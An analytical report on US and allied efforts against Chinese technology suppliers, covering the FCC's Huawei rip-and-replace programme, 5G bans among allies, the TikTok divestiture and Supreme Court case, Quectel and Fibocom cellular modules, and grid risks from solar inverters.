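Many carriers were reluctant to start dismantling a network when they had only two-fifths of the money needed to rebuild it. Viaero Wireless, which serves rural areas around Colorado and Nebraska, told the FCC that it could not finish without some assurance of further funding, and the FCC gave it more time. The shortfall lasted until December 2024, when Congress authorised the FCC to borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025 and raised the smaller carriers' allocations to 100% of their approved estimates. It paid out the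 first of the new money on 8 May 2025, which set a deadline of 8 May 2026.

The FCC has already repaid the loan with proceeds from its June 2026 auction of radio spectrum, which drew $3.572 billion in winning bids, according to RBR's *FCC Repays Big Treasury Loan Following Auction Success*. The public still bears the cost, because the government could have spent that auction revenue on something else. The extra money did not cover every carrier's costs in full. Level 3, a larger carrier that the FCC had turned away for lack of funds, received 29.79% of its approved costs and has until May 2027 to finish.

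The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), sent to Congress on 15 June 2026, counted 53 of 126 projects as complete. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compared this with 13 in the December 2025 report. That comparison may overstate the increase, because six weeks earlier Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) described the 13 as participants that had begun the close-out process, the paperwork that follows the physical work. The comparable figure in June would be 22 projects.

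Counting projects is also a poor way to measure how much Huawei equipment is still in use. A project is one application, and a carrier can have several. Viaero has 22, so the completion rate will jump if that one carrier finishes. A project with no Huawei equipment left still counts as incomplete until the replacement works.

Spending is further behind. By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had provided in 2020 and about 30% of the full estimate. The figure will rise because carriers can file claims after they finish the work, but a large part of the borrowed money had evidently not been needed yet.

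On 1 May 2026 the FCC gave 26 companies more time to remove the equipment and wrote that it expected no further extensions to be necessary. It granted four more extensions on 10 June, in *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026). On 3 September, in another notice titled *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026), it gave four of those 26 companies a second extension, one of them until March 2027. Most of the other extended deadlines fell on 8 November. The FCC must report to Congress every 180 days, and its ninth report, due in mid-December 2026, should show how many carriers met the November deadline.

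### Why the work is slow

The most common complaint is that replacement equipment arrives late. About 35% of the carriers that filed updates in spring 2026 reported supply problems, up from 17% in the previous report to Congress. Some of these problems come from the boom in artificial intelligence. Viaero told the FCC that data centres were buying up the power distribution units it needed for its towers, and WorldCell Solutions could not get servers because of a global shortage of memory chips. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026) reported that the FCC rejected WorldCell's first request for more time in March. The FCC accepted a more detailed request in May.

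One missing part can delay work at a site, because a crew needs everything on hand before it climbs. Qualified tower crews are also scarce, since the large carriers and federally funded broadband projects need the same people. In northern Wisconsin, one tower owner bars crews it has not certified from its towers. When the crew Country Wireless had booked withdrew, the next one could not start until September.

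Permits take longest on public and tribal land. Union Telephone, which has 115 sites on such land, told the FCC that a permit typically takes 15 months and had sometimes taken 30 or even 51. The permit may then allow work for only three months of the year. Pine Belt Cellular cannot take some Huawei or ZTE equipment off one tower until someone removes a migratory bird's nest, although it says that no such equipment is still running in its network.

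Cases like Pine Belt's matter for judging the programme because replacing the equipment often takes longer than getting rid of it. Nemont, a Montana cooperative, had removed and disposed of all its old equipment before it finished installing the new equipment. Advantage Cellular had removed everything and was waiting for three pieces of replacement equipment. Carriers like these no longer have the security risk, and their remaining problem is how well their networks serve customers.

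That problem can be serious because in some places a small carrier is the only one with a usable signal. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, warned Congress in 2024 that without full funding some carriers might have to shut down parts of their networks, which could cut off emergency calls as well as ordinary service. The new money reduced that danger, but changing a live network is still risky. Many carriers can run old and new equipment side by side for a while, but Gogo cannot. It has to test its new system in flight, get aviation approval and then switch the whole country over at once, and its software supplier was many months late.

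Summit Ridge Group, a consultancy that works for several participants, asked the FCC to confirm that it would reimburse the cost of the closing paperwork and to allow more time to complete it (Neenan 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*).

### The campaign among allies

From 2018 the United States also pressed its allies to keep Huawei out of 5G, the generation of mobile networks they were about to build. Robert Strayer, a State Department official who led much of the effort, argued that technical testing could not establish whether the equipment was safe, because the supplier keeps changing a network's millions of lines of code. Passing an inspection gives little assurance if the supplier must obey a rival government and cannot challenge its orders in an independent court.

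Australia had adopted much the same reasoning by August 2018, when it excluded suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" from its 5G networks. Operators had traditionally kept distrusted suppliers out of the network's core and let them provide radios at the edge. Australia's signals intelligence agency also thought that this separation would no longer hold, because 5G moves sensitive functions towards the edge.

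This argument doesn't require evidence that Huawei has done anything wrong, so governments with little evidence could use it and Huawei could not rebut it. The company offered to open its source code and sign no-spying agreements, but neither would change which government it has to obey. The same reasoning can be applied to other countries. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to learn how to spy on foreign customers through its products, and Huawei's executives often brought this up. The United States replied that allies should distinguish between a friendly democracy and an authoritarian rival. Most of them did, but that is a judgment about governments, and a country with different allies could judge differently.

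US officials backed the argument with threats. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in February 2019 that it would be harder for the United States to work alongside countries that used Huawei equipment. The US ambassador in Berlin warned that Germany could lose some access to American intelligence.

The American argument that Huawei could not be trusted was not enough to change British policy; it took US sanctions, which altered the equipment itself. Britain had supervised Huawei's equipment for years through an evaluation centre, and in January 2020 it decided to keep the company out of the core of its networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. That May, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with US technology, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for products built with unfamiliar substitutes. In July the government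 banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove any already installed by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the change to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

Germany moved more slowly because its operators depended on Huawei for more than half of their 5G radio equipment, by one consultancy's estimate. In July 2024 the government and the operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the 5G core by the end of 2026, and to replace the systems managing the radio and transport networks with other suppliers' software by the end of 2029. The antennas can stay. This plan treats control of the network as the main danger, and it is much cheaper than the American approach of destroying all the equipment.

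Other European countries took intermediate approaches. Sweden banned both companies from 5G in 2020. France did not impose a formal ban, but it issued time-limited permits that will force operators to remove most Huawei equipment by 2028. In January 2020 the European Union agreed on guidelines under which members should consider whether a foreign government could interfere with a supplier, but by June 2023 only ten of the 27 had used them to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making removal compulsory.

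The campaign had much less effect outside the rich democracies. Many operators in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia kept buying from Huawei, often for the same reasons carriers in Montana once had. In 2024 the company was still the world's largest seller of telecoms equipment.

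## TikTok: forcing a change of owner

US officials objected to TikTok, a video app, for much the same reason as they objected to Huawei: a company that has to obey the Chinese government controlled something Americans used every day. But TikTok also carries speech, which the First Amendment protects, so the company could make the government justify its objection in court. Judges then had to decide how much proof such an objection needs, a question they have barely addressed in the disputes over hardware.

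By January 2025 TikTok had more than 170 million users in the United States. A Californian company ran the app there, but its ultimate parent was ByteDance, a private company based in Beijing. ByteDance owned the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees, and developed and maintained it in China. President Trump tried to prohibit transactions with ByteDance in August 2020, but federal courts blocked him for exceeding his emergency powers. He also ordered ByteDance to sell its US business. The Biden administration negotiated with the company over safeguards through 2021 and 2022. Officials concluded that ByteDance's proposals left too much risk, and Congress then legislated.

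### The 2024 Act

The *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) names ByteDance and TikTok directly. The president can add other social apps with more than a million monthly users if a foreign adversary (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) controls the company and the app poses a significant threat to national security. A company counts as controlled if it has its headquarters, main business or legal home in one of these countries, if people or companies from there own at least 20% of it, or if it is subject to their direction. The definition doesn't require evidence that a foreign government has ever given the company an order.

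The Act regulates the companies that deliver an app and does not penalize its users. It prohibits app stores from distributing or updating a listed app in the United States, and hosting companies from running the servers behind it. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each US user who gained access to the app through a violation, or $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million users. A court was unlikely to impose that much, but the risk was too great for Apple and Google to take for one free app.

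ByteDance could avoid the prohibition through a "qualified divestiture", meaning a sale or similar deal. For a deal to qualify, the president must determine that no foreign adversary would control the app afterwards, and that the deal rules out any operational relationship between the US business and its former Chinese affiliates, including "any cooperation" over the recommendation algorithm and any agreement to share data. The Act gave ByteDance 270 days, until 19 January 2025, and allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was making progress. TikTok said a sale in that time was commercially impossible. The government did not dispute this, so the courts treated the law as an effective ban.

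### Data and covert influence

The government's main argument was that China could use the data TikTok collects to track federal employees, prepare blackmail or spy on companies. The app can collect a user's precise location, private messages and viewing history. If the user agrees to share a phone's contact list, it can also read the names, photos and notes stored there about people who have never used the app. The government also argued that whoever controls the algorithm could change what Americans see without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

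TikTok did not seriously contest how much data it collected. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information, and that Congress had left alone other apps that collect just as much. It also proposed milder remedies, such as disclosure rules, limits on data sharing or the security agreement it had already negotiated. On covert influence, it argued that a law aimed at what a platform might show people regulates the content of speech, which US courts almost never allow.

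There was some public evidence of misuse. A former head of security compliance at TikTok told Fortune (2024) that staff had routinely shared US users' data on internal systems that ByteDance controlled, at least until he left in 2022. ByteDance also confirmed that employees had looked at journalists' data during an internal investigation (Open Terms Archive, *The TikTok saga*). Both are good reasons to distrust the company's internal controls, but neither involved the Chinese government obtaining the data.

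### TikTok v. Garland

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case and two days before the deadline. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to a law about corporate control. They reviewed the Act under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden substantially more speech than necessary. This is an easier test than strict scrutiny, which applies to laws that restrict speech because of its content and requires them to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

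The Supreme Court could apply intermediate scrutiny because it relied only on the data argument, which does not depend on what anyone says on TikTok. The appeals court had also accepted the covert-influence argument, but the Supreme Court did not need to consider it because it found that Congress would have passed the Act for the sake of the data alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but doubted that the law was content-neutral, was glad the Court left covert influence out, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion".

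The Court required fairly little proof. It held that the law could stand even if China "has not yet leveraged its relationship with ByteDance" to get the data. The government needed only a reasonable inference, based on substantial evidence, that China might do so, and the justices gave Congress wide latitude in predicting threats. They cited the amount of data TikTok collected, China's legal power to demand it and China's long record of gathering data on Americans. They did not look at the classified evidence, so the ruling rests entirely on the public record. In the terms used for equipment, the government had to show a capability and a plausible motive, but did not have to show that China had already acted.

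The Court also explained why milder remedies would not be enough. The government said ByteDance had refused to stop sending US data to China to train the algorithm, and officials doubted that they could monitor what ByteDance and TikTok shared. Justice Gorsuch added that TikTok's software might be too large and complex for investigators to detect a violation.

Under this reasoning, the supplier's home law was a risk in itself, much as it had been under Australia's 5G rule. TikTok had already proposed Project Texas, a plan to store Americans' data under US supervision, but only a new owner could free the app from Chinese law. A foreign government that used this argument against American suppliers would be relying on only part of the ruling, because the justices also considered the US government's formal designation of China as an adversary.

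### What the ruling leaves open about hardware

The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their decision and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. The case concerned the data of 170 million people, and the justices said nothing about sabotage or remote shutdown, the main fears about inverters and cranes. They also did not consider whether a government may make owners remove equipment they have already paid for, or who should bear the cost.

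The ruling also concerns an Act of Congress rather than an agency's decision. When the FCC or the Commerce Department restricts a product, the manufacturer usually argues that the agency exceeded its powers or failed to explain itself, as Hikvision and Dahua did with some success. Deference to Congress's predictions does not settle that kind of case. But most hardware makers have no speech claim, so if they challenged a ban on constitutional grounds, the government would probably have to meet an even easier test than the one it met in TikTok's case.

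### A year of delays

President Biden, who had one day left in office when the deadline came, said he would not enforce it (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok shut down its US service on the night of 18 January and restored it within a day. Trump had changed his mind about the app since 2020 and had asked the Court to delay the ban. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act until 5 April. He then extended the delay three times, to 19 June, 17 September and 16 December.

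The White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025), signed on 25 September, declared a proposed deal to be a qualified divestiture and allowed another 120 days to complete it. The Act had allowed a single extension of 90 days. The order also ruled out the Justice Department ever penalising anyone for keeping TikTok running in the meantime. Companies had faced penalties of $5,000 a user. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat who had opposed the Act, called the repeated delays illegal in a letter to the new US company (Markey 2026).

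By then TikTok had become part of the trade negotiations with China. Trump said in March 2025 that he might lower tariffs a little in return for Beijing's help with a sale. He needed that help because China's export rules have covered recommendation algorithms since 2020, so ByteDance needed official permission to hand over TikTok's. In September, US and Chinese officials agreed on the outline of a deal at talks in Madrid that also dealt with tariffs. The final structure looked largely unchanged, according to *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy.

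The Chinese government, which Congress wanted to shut out, thus had a say in the remedy. The danger may still have been real, since an administration can believe in a risk and still trade concessions over it. But TikTok ran for a year under an owner that Congress had judged too dangerous while the two governments discussed terms. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the US may relax a security restriction if the target's home country has something to offer. ZTE's recovery from its export ban in 2018 supports the same conclusion.

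### Who controls the joint venture

The deal closed on 22 January 2026 and created a company called TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Oracle, the US software company, and two investment firms, Silver Lake of California and MGX of Abu Dhabi, own 15% each. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the Act would have counted the venture as Chinese-controlled. That stake still makes it the largest single shareholder, as Yicai's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* pointed out. DW reported in December, when the parties signed, that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold another 30.1%. ByteDance and its investors therefore own about half of the venture, although many of those investors are American.

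According to the investors' announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture keeps US users' data in Oracle's cloud, decides what content to remove and reviews the source code with Oracle's help. Companies that ByteDance still owns outright run advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States, and manage the links between the US app and the global one. Americans hold a majority of the venture's seven board seats, and TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, has another. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like what ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

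Most of the criticism concerns the algorithm, which ByteDance licenses to the venture and the venture retrains on US users' data. Michigan Public (2026) noted that this is hard to reconcile with the Act's ban on "any cooperation" over a recommendation algorithm, and Markey called the licence exactly the kind of relationship Congress had meant to end. The executive order's justification is that the venture will operate the algorithm and "trusted security partners" will monitor it. That seems a weak reading of "any", but the Act lets the president decide whether the arrangement complies.

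Retraining changes what a model has learned from its data, but not necessarily the code around it. Markey complained that the venture had not said which parts it would retrain or when, and he doubted that reviewers could find a hidden instruction in an estimated two billion lines of code. According to a Justice Department official, Oracle had once estimated that a review would take three years. Markey imagined ByteDance disguising a malicious change as an urgent security fix, which would force the venture to choose between leaving its users exposed and installing code it had not properly checked. Owners of routers and cranes face the same choice whenever their supplier sends an update. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) also warned that the deal left concerns about backdoors unresolved.

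If the safeguards work as described, the arrangement addresses the data risk better than the influence risk. US data would stay in a US cloud, which would remove much of the risk the Supreme Court relied on. ByteDance's code would still help decide what Americans watch, but the Court never ruled on whether that risk could justify the law.

### The position in late 2026

A separate law from 2022 banned TikTok from federal devices, along with any successor from "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion dated 16 July, concludes that "owned" means holding a controlling stake, so the ban no longer applies and each agency can decide whether to allow the app. The department's lawyers conceded that comparing the two laws could also support the opposite reading, since the 2022 law has no exception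 for a divestiture. They relied on a letter from the venture's general counsel for the facts about its safeguards, and they did not discuss the algorithm licence.

*TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quoted experts who said the decision showed that the earlier restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. The role of ownership was already clear, because Congress had written an ownership test into the Act. The criticism is stronger on evidence. Officials had rejected ByteDance's proposed safeguards in 2022 partly because they could not verify compliance, but four years later the Justice Department accepted the new company's description of its own safeguards.

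Some members of Congress remain unconvinced. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing the US news site The Information, reported in November that TikTok representatives would appear at a public round table of the House select committee on 15 December. They were to answer questions about Chinese influence over the algorithm and the protection of Americans' data. The venture's security chief, Will Farrell, had been due to speak at a similar event in August, but the company withdrew.

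## Cellular modules: a Chinese part inside other companies' products

A cellular module is the small radio unit that a manufacturer solders onto a circuit board to connect a product to the mobile network. The finished product carries the manufacturer's brand, so hardly any buyers choose the module, and they have no easy way to learn who made it. The maker is often Quectel, of Shanghai, or Fibocom, of Shenzhen, the world's two largest module suppliers.

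### A small computer with a radio

A module contains much of what is in a mobile phone, but no screen or battery. China Money Network's *China’s Fibocom Pitches Cat M Module as a Buffer* (2026) describes one that measures 17.7 by 15.8 millimetres. It combines a communications processor with radio and power-management circuits, 8 MB of working memory and 16 MB of flash memory for software. Customers can run their own application on it, so the module may be the only computer in a simple product.

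Manufacturers buy modules because designing a cellular radio is specialised work, and each design has to pass tests set by regulators and mobile operators. A water meter maker can skip most of that by buying a module that has already passed. A mobile connection also works where there is no Wi-Fi, and the installer doesn't have to ask a householder or a hospital for access to their network. Modules send readings from electricity meters and hospital monitors, connect cars to their makers, and report faults in pipelines and traffic signals.

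The modules also stay in use for a long time. Smart-metering projects can run for 10 to 15 years, and switching to a different module platform may mean changing the hardware, adapting the firmware and repeating certifications. A utility that picks a cheap module today may still depend on the module's maker around 2040.

### How an update reaches the module

Modules update much like other connected devices, except that two companies may be involved. The module maker writes and signs the new firmware, perhaps to fix a bug or meet a mobile operator's new requirement. It then hosts the package on its own server or gives it to the device's manufacturer to host. The device's main processor can send the module a command to fetch the package, or software in the module can check a server on a schedule.

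The main factual dispute is over who controls the server and the command. WireScreen's *The Module Wars* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells supply-chain data, describes updates as pushed by the module maker. In 2023, Quectel responded to similar claims by saying that the device manufacturer manages firmware updates and that remote management works only through that manufacturer's platform. Both descriptions could be right for different products, since a device manufacturer can switch off the module maker's update channel or run its own server. WireScreen leaves open how consistently manufacturers do so.

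Even where Quectel's description is accurate, a device manufacturer that approves an update usually receives finished code that it cannot fully inspect, so it controls when the update goes out but not what is in it. Firmware installed at the factory could also contain a hidden function, which would not need an update.

### What malicious firmware could and could not do

Everything a device sends over the mobile network passes through its module. If the device's main processor encrypts the data first, the module can read the data's destination, timing and volume, but not its contents. It can also estimate the device's location from the nearest mobile masts. In cheaper designs, the module often encrypts the data itself or runs the whole application, so malicious firmware could read the data before it is encrypted.

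Encryption does not stop a module from cutting the connection. Its firmware could switch off the radio, or corrupt itself so badly that a technician has to visit every device. The harm depends on what the device does without a connection. A smart meter would normally keep measuring, and the house would keep its power, but the utility would stop receiving readings. A pump that waits for remote instructions could stop working.

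Taking over the machine is harder. Many smart meters have a switch that lets the utility cut off a customer remotely, and a compromised module could try to forge that order. The forged order would fail if the meter's main processor checks that it came from the utility, but it might succeed if the processor accepts whatever the module passes on, or if the meter has no processor separate from the module.

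Montgomery and Burnham cite the remote locking of John Deere machines stolen from Melitopol as an example of what modules make possible. Quectel argues that in such cases the manufacturer shuts down its own controllers, and the module only provides the connection. Quectel's reading seems better, so the case is good evidence that a device manufacturer can control its products remotely, but much weaker evidence that a module maker can.

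Quectel also points out that critical infrastructure typically uses private access point names. An access point name identifies the gateway through which a device leaves the mobile network, and a private one can be set up to reach only the owner's systems, not the public internet. With a strict gateway, a module could not send data to a server in China or fetch an update from one. But the gateway would not stop firmware with a built-in timer from shutting the module down on a chosen date. These defences therefore protect better against spying than against sabotage, which is the bigger worry for a power grid.

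### Market shares and prices

Quectel shipped more than 100 million modules in 2024. WireScreen puts Quectel's share of global shipments at 40–45% and Fibocom's at about 10%, whereas Montgomery and Burnham put their combined share at nearly 45%. Market trackers define the market differently, which may explain the gap. Companies based in China shipped about 71% of all modules in the third quarter of 2025, by WireScreen's count, while Telit Cinterion and Semtech, the main US suppliers, together shipped about 10%. These figures are worldwide, and the shares in American infrastructure could be quite different.

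The evidence on prices is less solid. WireScreen reports that Chinese modules typically sell for 30–50% less than Western ones, but calls the comparison indicative rather than a measured series. It attributes the gap partly to tax breaks, export rebates and local government support, whose total value nobody has worked out. Montgomery and Burnham cite unattributed estimates that Quectel sells at 15–20% below its production cost. Quectel's sales volume could let it charge less than its rivals and still make a profit, so only the below-cost estimates, if correct, would mean that it was selling at a loss to win the market.

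Western suppliers have been leaving the market. Fibocom bought Rolling Wireless, a European supplier to carmakers, in 2023. The Swiss company u-blox announced in January 2025 that it would exit cellular modules, citing price pressure from Chinese rivals, and sold the business to Trasna that June. Each loss makes a ban harder to carry out because device manufacturers have fewer alternatives. Switching also takes them 12 to 18 months, WireScreen estimates.

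### From the FCC to the Pentagon

In August 2023 the leaders of the House committee on China asked the FCC to consider putting Quectel and Fibocom on the Covered List. They pointed to modules in first responders' body cameras and vehicles, and warned that whoever controlled a module could collect the device's data or disable it. The FCC can't list a company without a determination from another part of government, so its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, forwarded the request to the FBI, the Justice Department, the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and others. None of them had issued a determination on modules by July 2026.

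Quectel publicly answered the committee's letter point by point that September. Besides its argument about who controls updates, the company said that it has no access to data from devices in use and that it had hired Finite State, a US security firm, to audit its modules and try to break into them. Such an audit covers only the firmware versions tested.

In January 2024 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) also wrote to the defence and treasury secretaries about naming Quectel a Chinese military company. The Pentagon added Quectel to its list of such companies, the 1260H list, on 7 January 2025. Congressional investigators had alleged that Quectel was part of China's programme for sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Quectel (2025) replied that it does no military work in any country, and offered to undergo full audits to get off the list.

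On 11 May 2026 Quectel (2026) announced that it had sued the Pentagon. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that one of Quectel's key US suppliers had decided to end their relationship because of the listing, and that Quectel had warned the Pentagon of effects on the American car industry. The warning served Quectel's interests, but it also suggests that carmakers use its modules widely.

Federal judges had mostly sided with the Pentagon in such cases, including those brought by DJI and the Chinese sensor maker Hesai. In August 2026, however, an appeals court partly overturned a ruling against a drone maker because the Pentagon had given no public reason for its decision, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*. That may help Quectel if the Pentagon gave similarly little explanation for listing it. But Quectel's own case concerns its ties to the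 Chinese military, so the outcome would not settle whether its modules are safe.

### Why a purchasing ban misses the module

The listing's main legal effect comes from Section 805 of the 2024 NDAA, which banned direct Pentagon purchases starting in June 2026 and will ban indirect ones starting in June 2027. The ban on indirect purchases seems more important, because a module almost always reaches the government inside another company's product.

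The exemption for components weakens the 2027 rule, because federal procurement law defines a component as an item supplied to the government as part of an end item or of another component. A module soldered into a meter fits that description. On a plain reading, the rule will stop the Pentagon from buying Quectel modules separately, but not from buying meters that contain them. WireScreen calls the scope of the exemption contested and advises contractors to check their products anyway. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), even the first phase may have had little immediate impact, given the kinds of company on the list. Montgomery and Burnham want Congress to ban Pentagon purchases of Chinese modules specifically, and to order an audit of the ones already in its infrastructure.

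An audit would be slow because manufacturers rarely give buyers a full parts list. A router assembled in Vietnam and sold under an American brand can pass the country-of-origin test for federal purchases with an undisclosed Quectel module inside.

Even the module's own label may not show which company designed it. In December 2024 Quectel licensed its manufacturing technology and reference designs to Eagle Electronics, a startup that builds modules in Ohio. Finite State is to compile and audit the firmware in the United States. The arrangement would solve much of the remote-access problem if an American company actually builds the firmware from source code and controls the updates, but would change little besides the label if that company only assembles the hardware.

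### The FCC's component rule

The FCC restricts devices based on the parts inside them. Under a rule that took effect on 26 December 2025, the FCC (2025) stopped authorizing devices that contain a listed company's modular transmitter, a radio unit designed for installation in other products. Cellular modules are a typical example. The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted on 22 July, extended the ban to any "logic-bearing hardware component" from a company named on the Covered List. The extension took effect on 13 October.

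The new term covers almost any digital part. A component qualifies if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, or if it uses radio-frequency energy to process data. Chips, modules and most circuit boards with a processor qualify, while casings, simple resistors, plain battery cells and motors without a controller do not. The FCC chose 9,000 because 9 kilohertz is the lowest frequency at which it regulates interference, so it based the threshold more on its legal powers than on any judgment about danger.

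Manufacturers objected that the category was vague and would cover harmless parts. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, wanted to limit the rule to components that can route or read user data. The FCC answered that a compromised encryption chip might do neither and still contain a hidden function that stays dormant for years. It acknowledged the cost of checking suppliers but argued that manufacturers should bear it because their customers cannot inspect the parts. The FCC has a fair point about who can do the checking, but manufacturers will probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

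The FCC declined to extend the ban to parts from every company under a foreign adversary's control, citing weak support in the record and practical difficulties. It also left out software and firmware made by listed companies, again citing a lack of support, as well as the difficulty of enforcement. Leaving out firmware is awkward because it is the part of a module that the maker can change after selling it.

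The FCC first used the rule on 22 October, against a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon (Smalley 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). Restrictions on a listed company also apply to its subsidiaries and affiliates, and manufacturers have no central list of the firms whose parts trigger the ban, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

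### A smart meter under the rule

To apply the rule to a new smart meter, the FCC has to ask whether it would refuse the meter if the part's maker had built the whole meter. Suppose an American company's meter contains a communications chip from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The Covered List includes all of Huawei's telecoms equipment, and a Huawei-built meter that reports over a mobile network would probably count as telecoms equipment, so the FCC would refuse to authorize the American company's meter.

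The same meter could still get approval with a Quectel or Fibocom module. The component rule applies only to companies the Covered List identifies, and neither company was on the list in July 2026, according to WireScreen. The *Covered List Roundup* shows that modules were not among the list's foreign-made categories in late October. The meter could also get approval with a module from China Mobile's equipment business. The parent company's US telecoms services are on the list, but under the FCC's rules, listing a service does not affect equipment approvals.

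A national security determination against Quectel's communications equipment would immediately block new authorizations for meters that contain its modules, without another change to the component rule. It would do the same for cars, payment terminals and any other product that contains a Quectel module and needs a new authorization. The number of products affected may help explain why no agency has issued a determination, since the remaining suppliers might struggle to meet demand.

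The FCC's component rule left existing authorizations in place, so the manufacturer could keep selling an already approved meter unless the agency blocked it separately. Utilities could keep meters they had already installed.

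## Solar inverters: remote shutdown and undocumented radios

The claim that some Chinese solar inverters contained radios not listed in their product documents was more alarming than the claims about cellular modules. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid and household appliances use, and matches its output to the grid's voltage and frequency. In most solar installations it is the main digital component, so it handles communications for the whole site.

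A home inverter usually connects through the owner's Wi-Fi or its own SIM card and sends readings to the manufacturer's cloud server. The owner can check the panels on an app, and an installer can diagnose a fault without a visit. Other companies, such as those that run many homes' panels and batteries as one power plant, generally connect through the same cloud, so the manufacturer decides how much access everyone else gets. Some manufacturers limit the warranty if an inverter stays offline. Operators of large solar farms usually end the manufacturer's direct access once the plant is running but still depend on the manufacturer for firmware, according to *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the consultancy DNV for SolarPower Europe, the European solar industry's trade association.

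### How a mass shutdown could unbalance a grid

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. If a large power station fails, the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in the United States, starts to fall, and other generators have seconds to make up the difference. Operators in continental Europe keep enough fast reserves to cover the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. These reserves were sufficient in 2023, when two French nuclear plants tripped at the same moment and the grid lost 2.66 GW. The frequency dropped only to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which automatic systems start cutting off customers.

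A medium-sized inverter manufacturer could in principle remove more than that. GoodWe, a Chinese company, shipped inverters with a combined capacity of about 17 GW to Europe between 2015 and 2023, by DNV's count. About 65% of Europe's solar capacity is on roofs, where manufacturers usually keep direct access. DNV assumed that 70% of home and small commercial systems are online, and thought the true figure was above 90%. If GoodWe's inverters follow the European pattern and are running at half their rated output on a bright day, a single shutdown command would remove:

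17 GW × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.50 ≈ 3.9 GW

On a cloudy day with output at 30%, the loss would be about 2.3 GW, which the reserves should cover, and at night it would be close to zero. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because some of the inverters shipped were still in warehouses or have since been retired. But the same calculation gives about 26 GW for Huawei, the market leader, which shipped 114 GW.

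It also gives 3.9 GW for Fronius, an Austrian company that shipped as much as GoodWe. A manufacturer's capability depends on how many connected inverters it has sold, wherever it is based. SolarPower Europe's study found that more than a dozen Western and non-Western manufacturers each control well over 3 GW. A hacker who broke into any of these manufacturers might be able to do what a hostile government could order a Chinese manufacturer to do.

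DNV's simulations suggested that the European grid copes quite well with sudden losses of generation, so losing more than 3 GW would not necessarily cause a blackout. Its engineers were more worried about voltage. Inverters can supply or absorb reactive power, which does no useful work but helps to hold voltage steady. An attacker who switched many inverters from one to the other at once could make the local voltage swing. That could trip protective equipment at substations and other generators, and the outages could then spread. DNV could not say how far the grid's own controls would counteract this, and outsiders cannot check the detailed results because the trade association withheld them as too sensitive. DW's *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (2026) reported that experts thought a Europe-wide blackout unlikely but regional disruption possible.

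In the United States, the exposure is greater in larger solar projects than in homes. Huawei left the US inverter market in 2019, and the US companies Enphase and Tesla and Israel's SolarEdge together supply about 80% of home inverters. Chinese manufacturers have about 60% of the market for larger projects, as St. John reported in *Trump admin bans 'new' foreign-made inverters. What does that mean?* Utilities typically put a firewall between such equipment and the internet. A hidden radio would matter most at these sites because it could bypass the firewall.

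### The Reuters report

Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that US experts who take apart grid equipment to check for security problems had found communication devices not listed in the product documents inside some Chinese inverters. One source said that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries they had examined. The Watch, a US military magazine, later republished the story.

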